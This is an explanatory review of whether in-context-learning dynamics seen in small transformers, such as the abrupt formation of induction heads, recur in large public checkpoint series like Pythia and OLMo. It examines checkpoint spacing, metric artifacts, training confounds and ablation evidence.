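# Do the training dynamics of in-context learning in toy models recur in large-scale language-model pretraining?

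## What was seen in small training runs, and how can it be looked for in large ones?

In-context learning (ICL) is the use of information in a prompt to predict better, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually supply the fourth translation, although nobody trained it on that list. Models acquire this ability during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Most of the detailed knowledge of how ICL arises comes from small versions of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers can train these small models quickly and then examine their internal workings. Large models are far too expensive to study this way, but several developers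 have published copies of their models from successive points of pretraining, which researchers can use to check whether the findings from small models also hold in large ones.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each training step it predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one step, and a training run's checkpoints form its checkpoint series.

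A model can predict well without using the prompt's examples. When it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it relies on in-weights learning, meaning that it answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

The best-understood mechanism for ICL is the induction head, a type of attention head. At each position, an attention head in a transformer gives the current and earlier positions weights that sum to 1, and carries over information from them in proportion to those weights. Suppose a story mentions the invented name Zorbel Quint, and Zorbel appears again 200 tokens later. An induction head at the second Zorbel attends to Quint and raises the probability that Quint comes next. In general, it continues A B ... A with B, whatever A and B are, so it also works for names that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and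 colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism in two-layer models as a pair of heads. A head in the earlier layer copies information about the preceding token into each position, and the induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token is A.

In larger models the wiring is harder to read off, so Olsson and colleagues define the heads by what they do on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice in a row. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. The prefix-matching score puts a number on the attention part. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compute it for a random sequence of n tokens (normally 50) as

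score = (1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1 to 2n,

where α(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from position i to position j. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the head's attention lands on the one token that induction would pick.

ICL has at least two common measures. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a task after seeing a few examples. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so it is negative when context helps, and more negative when it helps more. This score doesn't require choosing a task, but it combines all the benefits of a longer context. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

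### Four findings from small runs

A toy run trains a small transformer on synthetic data designed to isolate one behaviour. Four findings from toy runs, or from language models not much bigger, are worth looking for in large training runs.

- Induction heads form abruptly. In every model with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues saw them appear during a short phase change early in training, along with a bump in the loss and most of the gain in the in-context learning score.
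- The loss sits on a plateau and then drops. In toy tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, training can go on for a long time with hardly any improvement, although a much better solution is within the model's reach, and then the loss falls quickly.
- Learning passes through ordered stages. In a task by Edelman and colleagues, as Aoyama and colleagues summarise it, a transformer sees sequences from ever-changing random processes over a few symbols, and its predictions match first a uniform guess, then the frequencies of single symbols in the prompt, and only then the frequencies of pairs.
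- ICL can be transient. In some toy runs where both the prompt and the weights can supply the answer, the model first learns to use the prompt and then gradually stops doing so, while the training loss goes on falling.

### The public checkpoint series

This research mainly uses Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. They saved each model at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, which gives 154 checkpoints per model. An older version of the suite, which they replaced in March 2023, lacks the checkpoints before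 step 1,000 and used batches twice as large for three of the sizes, so results from before that date may not match later ones.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added repeat runs of the small sizes on the same grid.

The other main source is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists the checkpoints of two older members, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. For OLMo 2, Ai2's code repository promises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The 1B model's main series seems to have fewer than that, at least early on. Ai2 later made a supplementary series, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, to fill the gap, and between steps 0 and 37,000 the two series share only steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The supplement is a re-run from the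 same starting weights, but Ai2 warns that it is not identical to the original, because training at this scale is not deterministic.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) lists a first checkpoint at 1 billion tokens for OLMo 2 7B, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how the model's training steps correspond to tokens. Olmo 3 is the newest family with a usable record of early training. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* gives its token budget, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists individual steps. In the table's OLMo rows, tokens per step is total tokens divided by the number of steps.

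| Series | Tokens per step | First checkpoint after step 0 | Spacing | Total tokens (main stage) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M–12B | 2.1M | 2.1M tokens (step 1) | doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | 300B | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias, 14M–410M | 2.1M | 2.1M tokens (step 1) | as Pythia | 300B | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B | 2.1M | 2B tokens (step 1,000) | every 1,000 steps | 3,048B | Xu; Aoyama and colleagues for the spacing |
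| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.2M | 20B tokens (step 5,000) | multiples of 5,000 steps in Xu's sample | 5,117B | Xu |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1M | 21B tokens (step 10,000) | every 10,000 steps early on | about 4,000B | Ai2; *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* |
| OLMo 2 1B, early re-run | 2.1M | 2.1B tokens (step 1,000) | every 1,000 steps | about 78B | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2M | about 1B tokens | at least every 1,000 steps | about 3,900B | *Left-right asymmetry*; Ai2 |
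| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2M | 4.2B tokens (step 1,000) | multiples of 1,000 steps | 5,930B | Ai2; *Tracing Morphology* |

Steps are a poor unit for comparing rows. At step 10,000, the 1B version of OLMo 2 has been trained on 21 billion tokens and the 7B version on 42 billion, so training progress is given in tokens wherever possible from here on.

Only Pythia and its offshoot have checkpoints from the first billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia for their large-model checks because they judged it the only family with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming.

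If an event has already happened by the first available checkpoint, that checkpoint gives only an upper limit on when it happened. Xu reports induction heads in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens, but that is the first available checkpoint, and the heads may have formed much earlier. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* likewise finds that OLMo 2 models can copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoints it examined, 21 and 42 billion tokens.

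Researchers also skip some of the available checkpoints, since evaluating each one takes computing time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares four model families at reported intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens, though it also mentions about 20 checkpoints over the first trillion tokens, which would make the intervals nearer 50 billion. That spacing is reasonable for skills that develop over hundreds of billions of tokens, but an event that is over by 5 billion falls entirely before the second measurement.

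### How a curve can look abrupt without being so

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, places the phase change in the models of Olsson and colleagues at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. How abrupt the change looks depends on the graph's horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, it spans one doubling. Pythia's run from step 1 to step 143,000 covers about 17 doublings, so on a graph 15 centimetres wide the change would appear as a slope just under 9 millimetres wide. On a linear axis, the same 2.5 billion tokens are 0.8% of the run, so the change would be a little over a millimetre wide and look almost vertical. On a linear graph of Olmo 3's run, it would be narrower than the printed line.

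A log axis can also make a gradual rise late in training look sudden, because each doubling there covers a huge amount of data. For example, a quantity that approaches its final value exponentially changes fastest at the start and then keeps slowing, with no threshold. Plotted against the logarithm of time, it follows an S-curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. It climbs from 10% to 90% of the way to its final value in about four and a half doublings of time.

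Xu's study has a real case of this kind. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that send most of their attention to the first token of the text (an "attention sink") rises from 7% to 70% between two consecutive checkpoints in Xu's sample of ten. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Sampling every 1,000 steps would add 69 checkpoints between them. The change may well be sharp, but a steady climb over those 147 billion tokens would have given the same two measurements.

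Even Pythia, the best public grid, has few checkpoints around the change. Those nearest the window of Olsson and colleagues are at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, and only the second, step 2,000, falls inside it. In Pythia the change seems to come a little earlier. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed five Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters and found a highest prefix-matching score of 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens (step 512) and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, about 2.1 billion (step 1,000). Over the same interval, the gain from having seen a random sequence before rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats. The change was therefore quick, taking at most 488 steps, or a third of one percent of the run. But no checkpoints were saved in between, so the released weights can't be used to tell whether it took 488 steps or 20. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which tracked 22 checkpoints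 each of two Pythia models, puts "sharp formation" at 1 to 4 billion tokens. That range covers only three saved steps, 512, 1,000 and 2,000, the last of which is slightly past its end.

Researchers who want to see training in more detail have to train their own models. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints, the first at 250,000 tokens.

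The choice of metric can make improvement look more abrupt than it is. Suppose a task counts as solved only if ten tokens in a row are right, and errors are independent. The score is then the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power. As per-token accuracy rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score rises from about 0.001 to 0.006, 0.03, 0.11 and 0.35, with most of the gain in the last step.

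Aoyama and colleagues show a mild form of the effect for induction. They measured how often a model's top prediction was the right B after A B ... A, and also the average rank of B among all tokens in the vocabulary. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures, as expected, since B can climb from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without changing accuracy. In their runs every measure still changed abruptly at around the same time, so requiring B to rank first delayed the jump in accuracy but didn't cause it.

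Relative thresholds are also sensitive to outliers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* first dated each event by when a score passed half of its maximum for that run. In one model, a late outlier raised that maximum and made the date unreliable, so the study switched to fixed thresholds.

Measurements at a model's output have a subtler problem. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out*, predictions pass through the readout, the final matrix that turns the network's internal state into a score for each token, and the readout is itself still changing during training. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B's internal state after "The keys to the cabinet" gives the wrong verb "is" a higher score than "are" when combined with that checkpoint's own readout, but the same state gives the correct "are" the higher score when combined with the readout from the end of training. In three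 Pythia models, the readout reorganises most between step 512 and about step 1,600, which is when induction heads appear. This problem affects the in-context learning score and few-shot accuracy, but not prefix-matching scores, which are computed directly from the attention pattern.

Xu had to run Pythia's early checkpoints in 32-bit precision because a nearly untrained model's tiny attention values underflow in 16-bit, making ratios computed from them meaningless.

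### What else changes during a run

Toy runs usually hold everything constant except the thing under study, but in pretraining runs other things change too, some of them at times that make the results harder to interpret.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts near zero and rises during a warm-up period before slowly declining. Van der Wal and colleagues put the end of warm-up in Pythia's runs at around step 2,000; He and colleagues used 1,430 steps in their small runs on Pythia's data. By either figure, induction heads form in Pythia while the learning rate is still rising and almost everything in the network is changing faster with each step. Van der Wal and colleagues found that internal representations of grammar and meaning also change most around step 2,000, roughly in line with the learning-rate schedule. A sudden change at that point could have a cause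 specific to ICL, or it could partly reflect the schedule. He and colleagues have direct evidence that learning rates affect when changes occur. In otherwise identical small runs, a higher learning rate for the readout alone made it develop earlier, and the model's answers sooner reflected what its internal state already encoded, with little effect on the final loss.

Changes in the data late in training can confound a test for transience. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages. Olmo 3 7B is trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of the main mixture, then 100 billion of a special mixture, then 50 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. According to Ai2's model card, the special mixture is 20% code and 19% mathematics, and also includes question-answer pairs and instructions. Such schedules are now common. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three pretraining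 stages, an annealing stage and a context extension for SmolLM2. A rise or fall in few-shot accuracy between stages is not evidence for or against transience, which is supposed to happen while the data stay the same. It is therefore safer to stop the test at the end of the main stage. Pythia's data mixture doesn't change, but the models trained on the de-duplicated Pile begin a second pass through it after 207 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that this hurt benchmark scores.

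The last confound is that each OLMo model, and each Pythia model above 410 million parameters, has only one public training run. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports about 100 retrieval heads (heads that fetch a relevant item from far back in a long text) in OLMo 2 during the first 2 trillion tokens of training, then a steep rise to between 300 and 449. The paper does not generalise from this result because, with one run, the jump might depend on that run's optimiser, data mixture or learning-rate schedule.

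The agreement among several Pythia sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share a batch size, context length and data order. An oddity in the text around step 900 would therefore affect all of them at once. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* makes a related point about its five models, whose jumps all fall in the same interval. This is consistent with the training configuration determining when the jump happens, but it leaves no way to measure how much the timing would vary by chance.

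PolyPythias is the main remedy for the lack of repeated runs. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which brought the total to ten per size and added about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new run has different starting weights and different batches, so their effects can't be separated. The runs mostly agree. At every size and seed, models begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000. At 410 million parameters, though, two of the ten runs had spikes in the loss and poor final scores, which no run at the smaller sizes did. Van der Wal and colleagues also divided each run into phases using statistics of its weights. At 160 million parameters, the first transition came at step 2,000 in every run. At 410 million, even without the two bad runs, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. These are phases of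 the weights, not of ICL, but the largest size with repeated runs is also the least regular, which is a reason for caution about the single runs at larger sizes.

### Tests for recurrence

A toy finding recurs at scale if it passes three tests.

A change can be called abrupt only if several checkpoints fall within it and the measure has no built-in threshold. Fewer checkpoints give only an upper limit on how long the change took. The spacing needed depends on the finding. Transience is slow and appears late in training, so a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens is enough, but for induction heads even Pythia's checkpoints are barely close enough together. Plateaus in the overall loss can be looked for at finer resolution, because developers record the loss as they train. Pythia's configuration sets a logging interval of 10 steps, while its weights were saved every 1,000 steps after step 1,000.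 An event that isn't seen can be counted as absent only if the measurements were frequent enough to detect it.

If the dynamics recur, events should happen in the same order in large models as in toy models. For example, if toy models learn the frequencies of single symbols before those of pairs, large models should too. To check this, at least one checkpoint has to fall between the two events. Using a different kind of measure for each event, such as an attention score for one and an accuracy for the other, is risky because they can appear in the wrong order if one measure registers the change later than the other.

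Two curves that rise together may have a common cause, such as the warm-up, so causal evidence of the same mechanism requires an experiment. The usual one is ablation, which means switching off the heads in question and seeing what the model can no longer do. This can be done at every saved checkpoint. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did it in OLMo 2 1B at 21 billion tokens, where switching off sixteen heads that detect repeated tokens turned a small preference for the right label (+0.11) into a clear preference against it (−1.96). As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, ablation shows that a head is necessary at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that requires intervening in training. Olsson and colleagues did so in small models by changing the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, and the gain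 in the in-context learning score moved with them. They describe their evidence for large models as correlational.

Intervening in the training of a released model requires repeating at least part of the run. Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia models, retraining them over the last 7% and 21% of the run with most masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, to see how the data affected gender bias. For induction heads, the relevant part is a short stretch at the beginning. Biderman and colleagues report that the full run of the 12B model took 72,300 GPU-hours, so the first 3,000 steps would take about 1,500. The rerun could use the same data in the same order and save checkpoints as often as needed.

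## Do induction heads appear suddenly in large runs?

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. To continue A B ... A with B, the induction head has to attend to B because A came just before it. But an attention head computes each of its weights by comparing the current position with one earlier position, and B's position initially holds no information about which token preceded it. The head in the earlier layer has to add that information. This is why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in single-layer models.

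### How the two heads work together

Take again the story in which the name Zorbel Quint appears once and Zorbel appears later on its own. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, splits the computation into four operations:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at Quint's position attends to the position just before it. This is the previous-token head, and it goes by position alone, whatever the tokens are.
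2. The previous-token head copies Zorbel's identity into Quint's position, where it sits apart from Quint's own identity.
3. In the later layer, the induction head at the second Zorbel compares "Zorbel" with the copied identities at all earlier positions. The match is at Quint, so the head attends there.
4. The induction head copies Quint's identity to the current position, which raises the probability that Quint comes next.

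The third operation compares the query the head computes at the current position with the key it computes at each earlier position.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description in two-layer models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an exact "attend to the previous token" rule avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. A simple rule for the induction head avoided only about 65%, and another 10% when the rule could also match on two preceding tokens instead of one. So real induction heads do somewhat more than this description covers.

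In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second route to the same result, in which an earlier head attends from the second Zorbel back to the first and copies its position. The induction head then attends one place further on.

### Why toy accounts expect a sudden start

A previous-token head barely lowers the loss unless a later head uses what it copies, and an induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head exists. So early in training, the gradients that would form either head are weak.

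A small calculation shows how this produces a jump. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a toy loss in which three learned vectors have to multiply to the right result. With single numbers instead of vectors, and a target of 1, it is

loss = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent then changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). The rate is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, and about 0.22 when they reach 0.5. Each number's growth speeds up the other two, so the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops. If b and c equal 1 from the start, the rate for a is 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly from the first step.

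Singh and colleagues then tested whether a real induction circuit behaves like this. They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position separately) on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The third image belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the answer could only come from the prompt. The models first levelled off at 50% accuracy, dividing probability between the two labels in the prompt, and then jumped to 99.99%.

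Singh and colleagues tested this by clamping part of the circuit, which means holding it in its finished form from the first training step while the rest learns. Clamping a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference to the shape of the loss curve. When they also clamped the previous-token head's copying, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they clamped the entire matching operation, the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output, and the loss fell along a smooth exponential with no jump. The curve was also closer to exponential when the model had to learn only the matching. They conclude that the jump comes from three parts that each develop smoothly: the previous-token head, the matching, and the copying to the output, which earlier accounts had mostly treated as easy.

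Reddy's experiments complicate the idea that the parts are useless until they are all there. Reddy's network has one attention head in each of two layers, with a classifier on top. It sees eight labelled items and has to label a ninth, out of 32 possible labels. Well before an induction head forms, the network slowly learns to guess one of the labels that occur in the prompt, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Reddy's simplified loss shows why this matters:

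loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N),  z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N),  y = αe^β/(e^β + N)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt and L is the number of possible labels. β is the strength of the previous-token head, α is the strength of the matching, and ξ measures how well the classifier reads labels from the state it receives. All three start at zero, where the loss has a slope only in the direction of ξ. The size of that slope is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or 0.044 with Reddy's numbers. The loss gains a slope in the direction of α once ξ has grown, and in the direction of β once α has grown. These last two steps go very fast because the exponentials are nested, and Reddy describes the loss as falling off a cliff.

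If every possible label always appears in the prompt, then L = N and the initial slope is zero. Reddy tried this in a simplified network with only three adjustable attention parameters. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network didn't learn the task reliably under this condition either. So at least in this task, the sudden improvement depends on an earlier, slower phase in which the model learns a cruder strategy that reduces the loss by itself.

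Neither experiment shows that ordinary text should produce an equally sharp jump. In both tasks almost all of the loss depends on the induction circuit, whereas most tokens in text are at least partly predictable without it. The previous-token head, which is half of the circuit, should also have other uses in text, such as helping to predict a word from the last two words instead of only the last one. It could therefore form before the other half. Reddy adds that larger models may use different mechanisms.

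### The original evidence

The claim that language models acquire induction heads abruptly, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats as an established result, goes back to Olsson and colleagues. They analysed 34 models, with one training run each. The small ones had one to six layers, some with feed-forward layers and some without. A "full-scale" series ran from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40 layers. (Xu describes the models as having at most 100 million parameters, which is wrong.)

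In every model with more than one layer, four things changed in the same stretch of training, which the paper places at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens:

- The in-context learning score grew in size from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there for the rest of training.
- Induction heads formed, as measured by prefix-matching scores.
- The loss curve had a bump, a short period of visibly steeper improvement. It was the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily.
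- The model's predictions changed direction. Olsson and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and reduced these lists to two dimensions. The path of each model through this plane turned sharply.

The opening of the first Harry Potter book illustrates the change. After the bump, a model is much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which it has seen earlier in the passage. But it gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This mistake is good evidence of induction heads, because an induction head would make it and a general improvement at English would not explain it.

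The paper's case that induction heads cause most ICL, in the sense of the in-context learning score, has six parts.

| Line of evidence | Kind | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the gain in the score appear together | Correlational | All sizes |
| Making induction heads easier to form moves the gain too | Causal | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads lowers the score's size | Causal | Small models only |
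| Some induction heads also do more abstract matching | Examples | 13 billion parameters |
| The known mechanism ought to help with later tokens | Theoretical | Worked out in two layers |
| Measurements look alike from small models to large | Analogy | All sizes |

The second line rests on a neat change to the architecture. In what the paper calls a smeared-key model, each head's key at a position is a mixture of that position's own key and the previous one's:

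new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A head can now match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. As predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it sooner than normal ones did.

For the third line of evidence, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each switching off one attention head. In small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, they consider the evidence clear that induction heads contribute to the score, but only suggestive that they contribute most of it. They did not run ablations on the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

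Removing one head at a time can also understate what the heads do. In Singh and colleagues' toy model, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. Yet the model reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and also with only the others. Because the heads are redundant, a small effect from removing one is weak evidence that it does nothing.

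In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random sequences also attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category in a made-up classification task. These examples show what induction heads can do in a large model, but a few examples can't show how much of its ICL they account for. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the bump may instead be when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads only the easiest result to measure.

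The evidence that induction heads appear suddenly in the large models is weaker than it looks in the graphs. Olsson and colleagues saved the full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled, or 14 to 15 times per run. One save falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion, or later for the two largest models, which had switched to bigger batches by then. At most one save therefore lies inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. These models had few induction heads at one save and many a save or two later, which could reflect either an abrupt change or a steady climb over a couple of billion tokens.

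The small models show the change in much finer detail, with 200 checkpoints saved 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, apart. The change appears at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. The learning rate was rising until 1.5 billion tokens, so the warm-up overlaps with the change, although the paper's main text says that no scheduled change lines up with it. The warm-up can't be the whole cause, because one-layer models trained on the same schedule had no bump unless they were given smeared keys, which made induction possible.

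### Dates from public checkpoints

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest receives misleading input. One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to give a later end year for a war that began in 1732. They then measured how strongly the attention heads in these circuits behave like induction heads and other known types of head.

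In most Pythia model sizes, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000. The ability to pick a later year followed immediately. Heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task emerged at 2 to 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and on the names task the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than mid-sized models.

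This agrees with Olsson and colleagues on when induction heads appear, but it is not a good test of whether they appear suddenly. Tigges and colleagues scored only heads that belonged to a task circuit, and they warn that circuits are mostly meaningless at early checkpoints, where the model can't yet do the task. They could therefore have missed an induction head that formed before it contributed to any of these tasks.

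In a June 2026 preprint, Xu screens every attention head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, whether or not the head takes part in a task. Xu tests each model at ten checkpoints (eight for OLMoE, according to one passage) on 2,000 random sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a pair A B once and ends with another A. A head's induction selectivity is its attention to B divided by a baseline for the other positions, and heads above 50 times the baseline count as part of the induction circuit. In sequences of this length, a head at that threshold gives B very roughly a sixth to a fifth of its attention.

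By this measure, Pythia 1B has at least three induction heads at step 3,000, OLMo 1B at step 11,000 and OLMoE at step 5,000. Multiplying by batch size gives 6.3, 23 and 21 billion tokens, or 2.1%, 0.8% and 0.4% of each run. Xu's summary that the circuits form within about the first 2% of training is correct. But step 5,000 is OLMoE's first public checkpoint, so its heads may have formed earlier. A percentage of the run is also an odd unit, because the same number of tokens is a smaller percentage of a longer run.

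Pythia's date is also only an upper limit. Xu's main sample has no checkpoint between step 512 and step 3,000, so a circuit that formed between them would be dated to step 3,000, or 6.3 billion tokens. Another table in the same preprint, made to check how much selectivity arises by chance, includes step 1,000, where the most selective head is already at 125 times the baseline. At step 512, the head that would later become the strongest was at 3.9 times the baseline. These figures compare the best of 128 heads with one particular head, but the preprint reports no head above 50 times the baseline until after step 512. Pythia 1B therefore had its first strong induction head by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, which is consistent with Tigges and colleagues and with the jump that *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found in smaller Pythia models.

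The date for OLMo 1B is uncertain because the preprint is inconsistent. Its text says induction appears at about 10 billion tokens, but one of its tables shows the first of the three final heads passing the screen at 2 billion, the earliest public checkpoint. (The same table shows a head passing at 0.5 billion tokens in Pythia, which also conflicts with the text.) If the table is right, OLMo may have started at the same time as Pythia and added heads more slowly, rather than starting after several times as many tokens, as the text implies.

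### Attention sinks are a different change

Xu asks whether attention sinks, heads that concentrate their attention on the first token of a text, form in the same event as induction heads. In OLMo 1B, half of all heads are sinks by 264 billion tokens, 11 times the token count at which three induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, half are sinks by 419 billion tokens, about 20 times the count for three induction heads. Xu says that both models trained on DCLM, a filtered web collection. In Pythia, which trained on the Pile, more than 10% of heads are already sinks at step 3,000, but the sampled checkpoints are too far apart to show which type formed first.

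The separation is real, but the factor of 10 to 20 depends on the choice of milestones, because three heads is a much lower threshold than half of all heads. In OLMoE, 3.5% of heads are already sinks at the first checkpoint and more than 10% are at the second, at 42 billion tokens, so the two patterns may well have begun close together. Sinks do keep spreading long after the first induction heads form. The two also differ in where they can form, as Xu finds no sinks in the first two layers of any of the three models at any checkpoint.

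Xu presents this as a refinement of Olsson and colleagues' "induction phase transition". But sinks were not among the four things they reported as changing together, and their claim doesn't require sinks to form during that transition. Xu's finding is therefore not evidence against it. The finding is a reason not to treat every sharp change in attention as the induction transition, since the abrupt-looking jump in OLMo's sinks between 117 and 264 billion tokens comes long after the first induction heads.

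### The heads keep changing

In short training runs, an induction head usually persists once it has formed. Tigges and colleagues point out that earlier studies of circuits over time stopped at 50 million tokens or fewer, and that parts of the model looked constant once they had formed. Over Pythia's 300 billion tokens, these parts do change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads took over the copying. The model still solved the task by the same steps, though different heads carried them out.

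Xu finds the same for induction heads. The overlap between the heads that pass the screen when the first ones appear and those that pass at the end of training (the number in both groups divided by the number in either) is 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, the two most selective early heads fall from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, while another rises from 25 to 165. OLMo's overlap is low only because it gains heads; it never loses one. Since these circuits have about three to six heads, a single head near the threshold can change the overlap considerably, though it stays between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moves the threshold from 30 to 100.

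A head can lose its induction pattern and still affect the model's predictions, so Xu also switched off the heads that had lost the pattern and measured how often the model's top prediction on the test sequences was right. In Pythia, switching them off lowered this accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they had just formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training, when they had all become attention sinks. In OLMoE, switching off such heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end of training.

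The difference lies in what the heads became. One OLMoE head had become a sink, and removing it made no clear difference. Another had become a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its own earlier occurrence, and removing it caused a drop of 3.1 points. A third had been a duplicate-token head throughout and had never passed the induction screen. Removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. This fits the second route to induction in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token. It also means that the screen misses some heads that induction depends on.

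A loss of 3 or 4 points is small in absolute terms, but it is most of the models' accuracy, because they get only 4 to 5% of these test sequences right at the end of training. Accuracy must have been higher early on, when removing a few heads lowered it by more than 10 points. Xu doesn't investigate this decline, and a test with one pair hidden in random tokens is very different from normal text. All of the ablations also come from two models with one training run each, and only OLMoE has induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

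Because of this turnover, a large model's set of induction heads continues to change after the early burst, whereas a toy model's set is more or less final by then. The turnover doesn't affect when induction first appears.

### How sudden is the start?

Pythia still has the most closely spaced public checkpoints. In the models with the clearest measurements, induction heads start to form between steps 512 and 1,000, which is slightly less than one doubling of training time. Over that interval, the highest prefix-matching score rose 49-fold in the five models of *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. A score proportional to training time would have about doubled, whereas a 49-fold rise requires growth with nearly the sixth power of training time.

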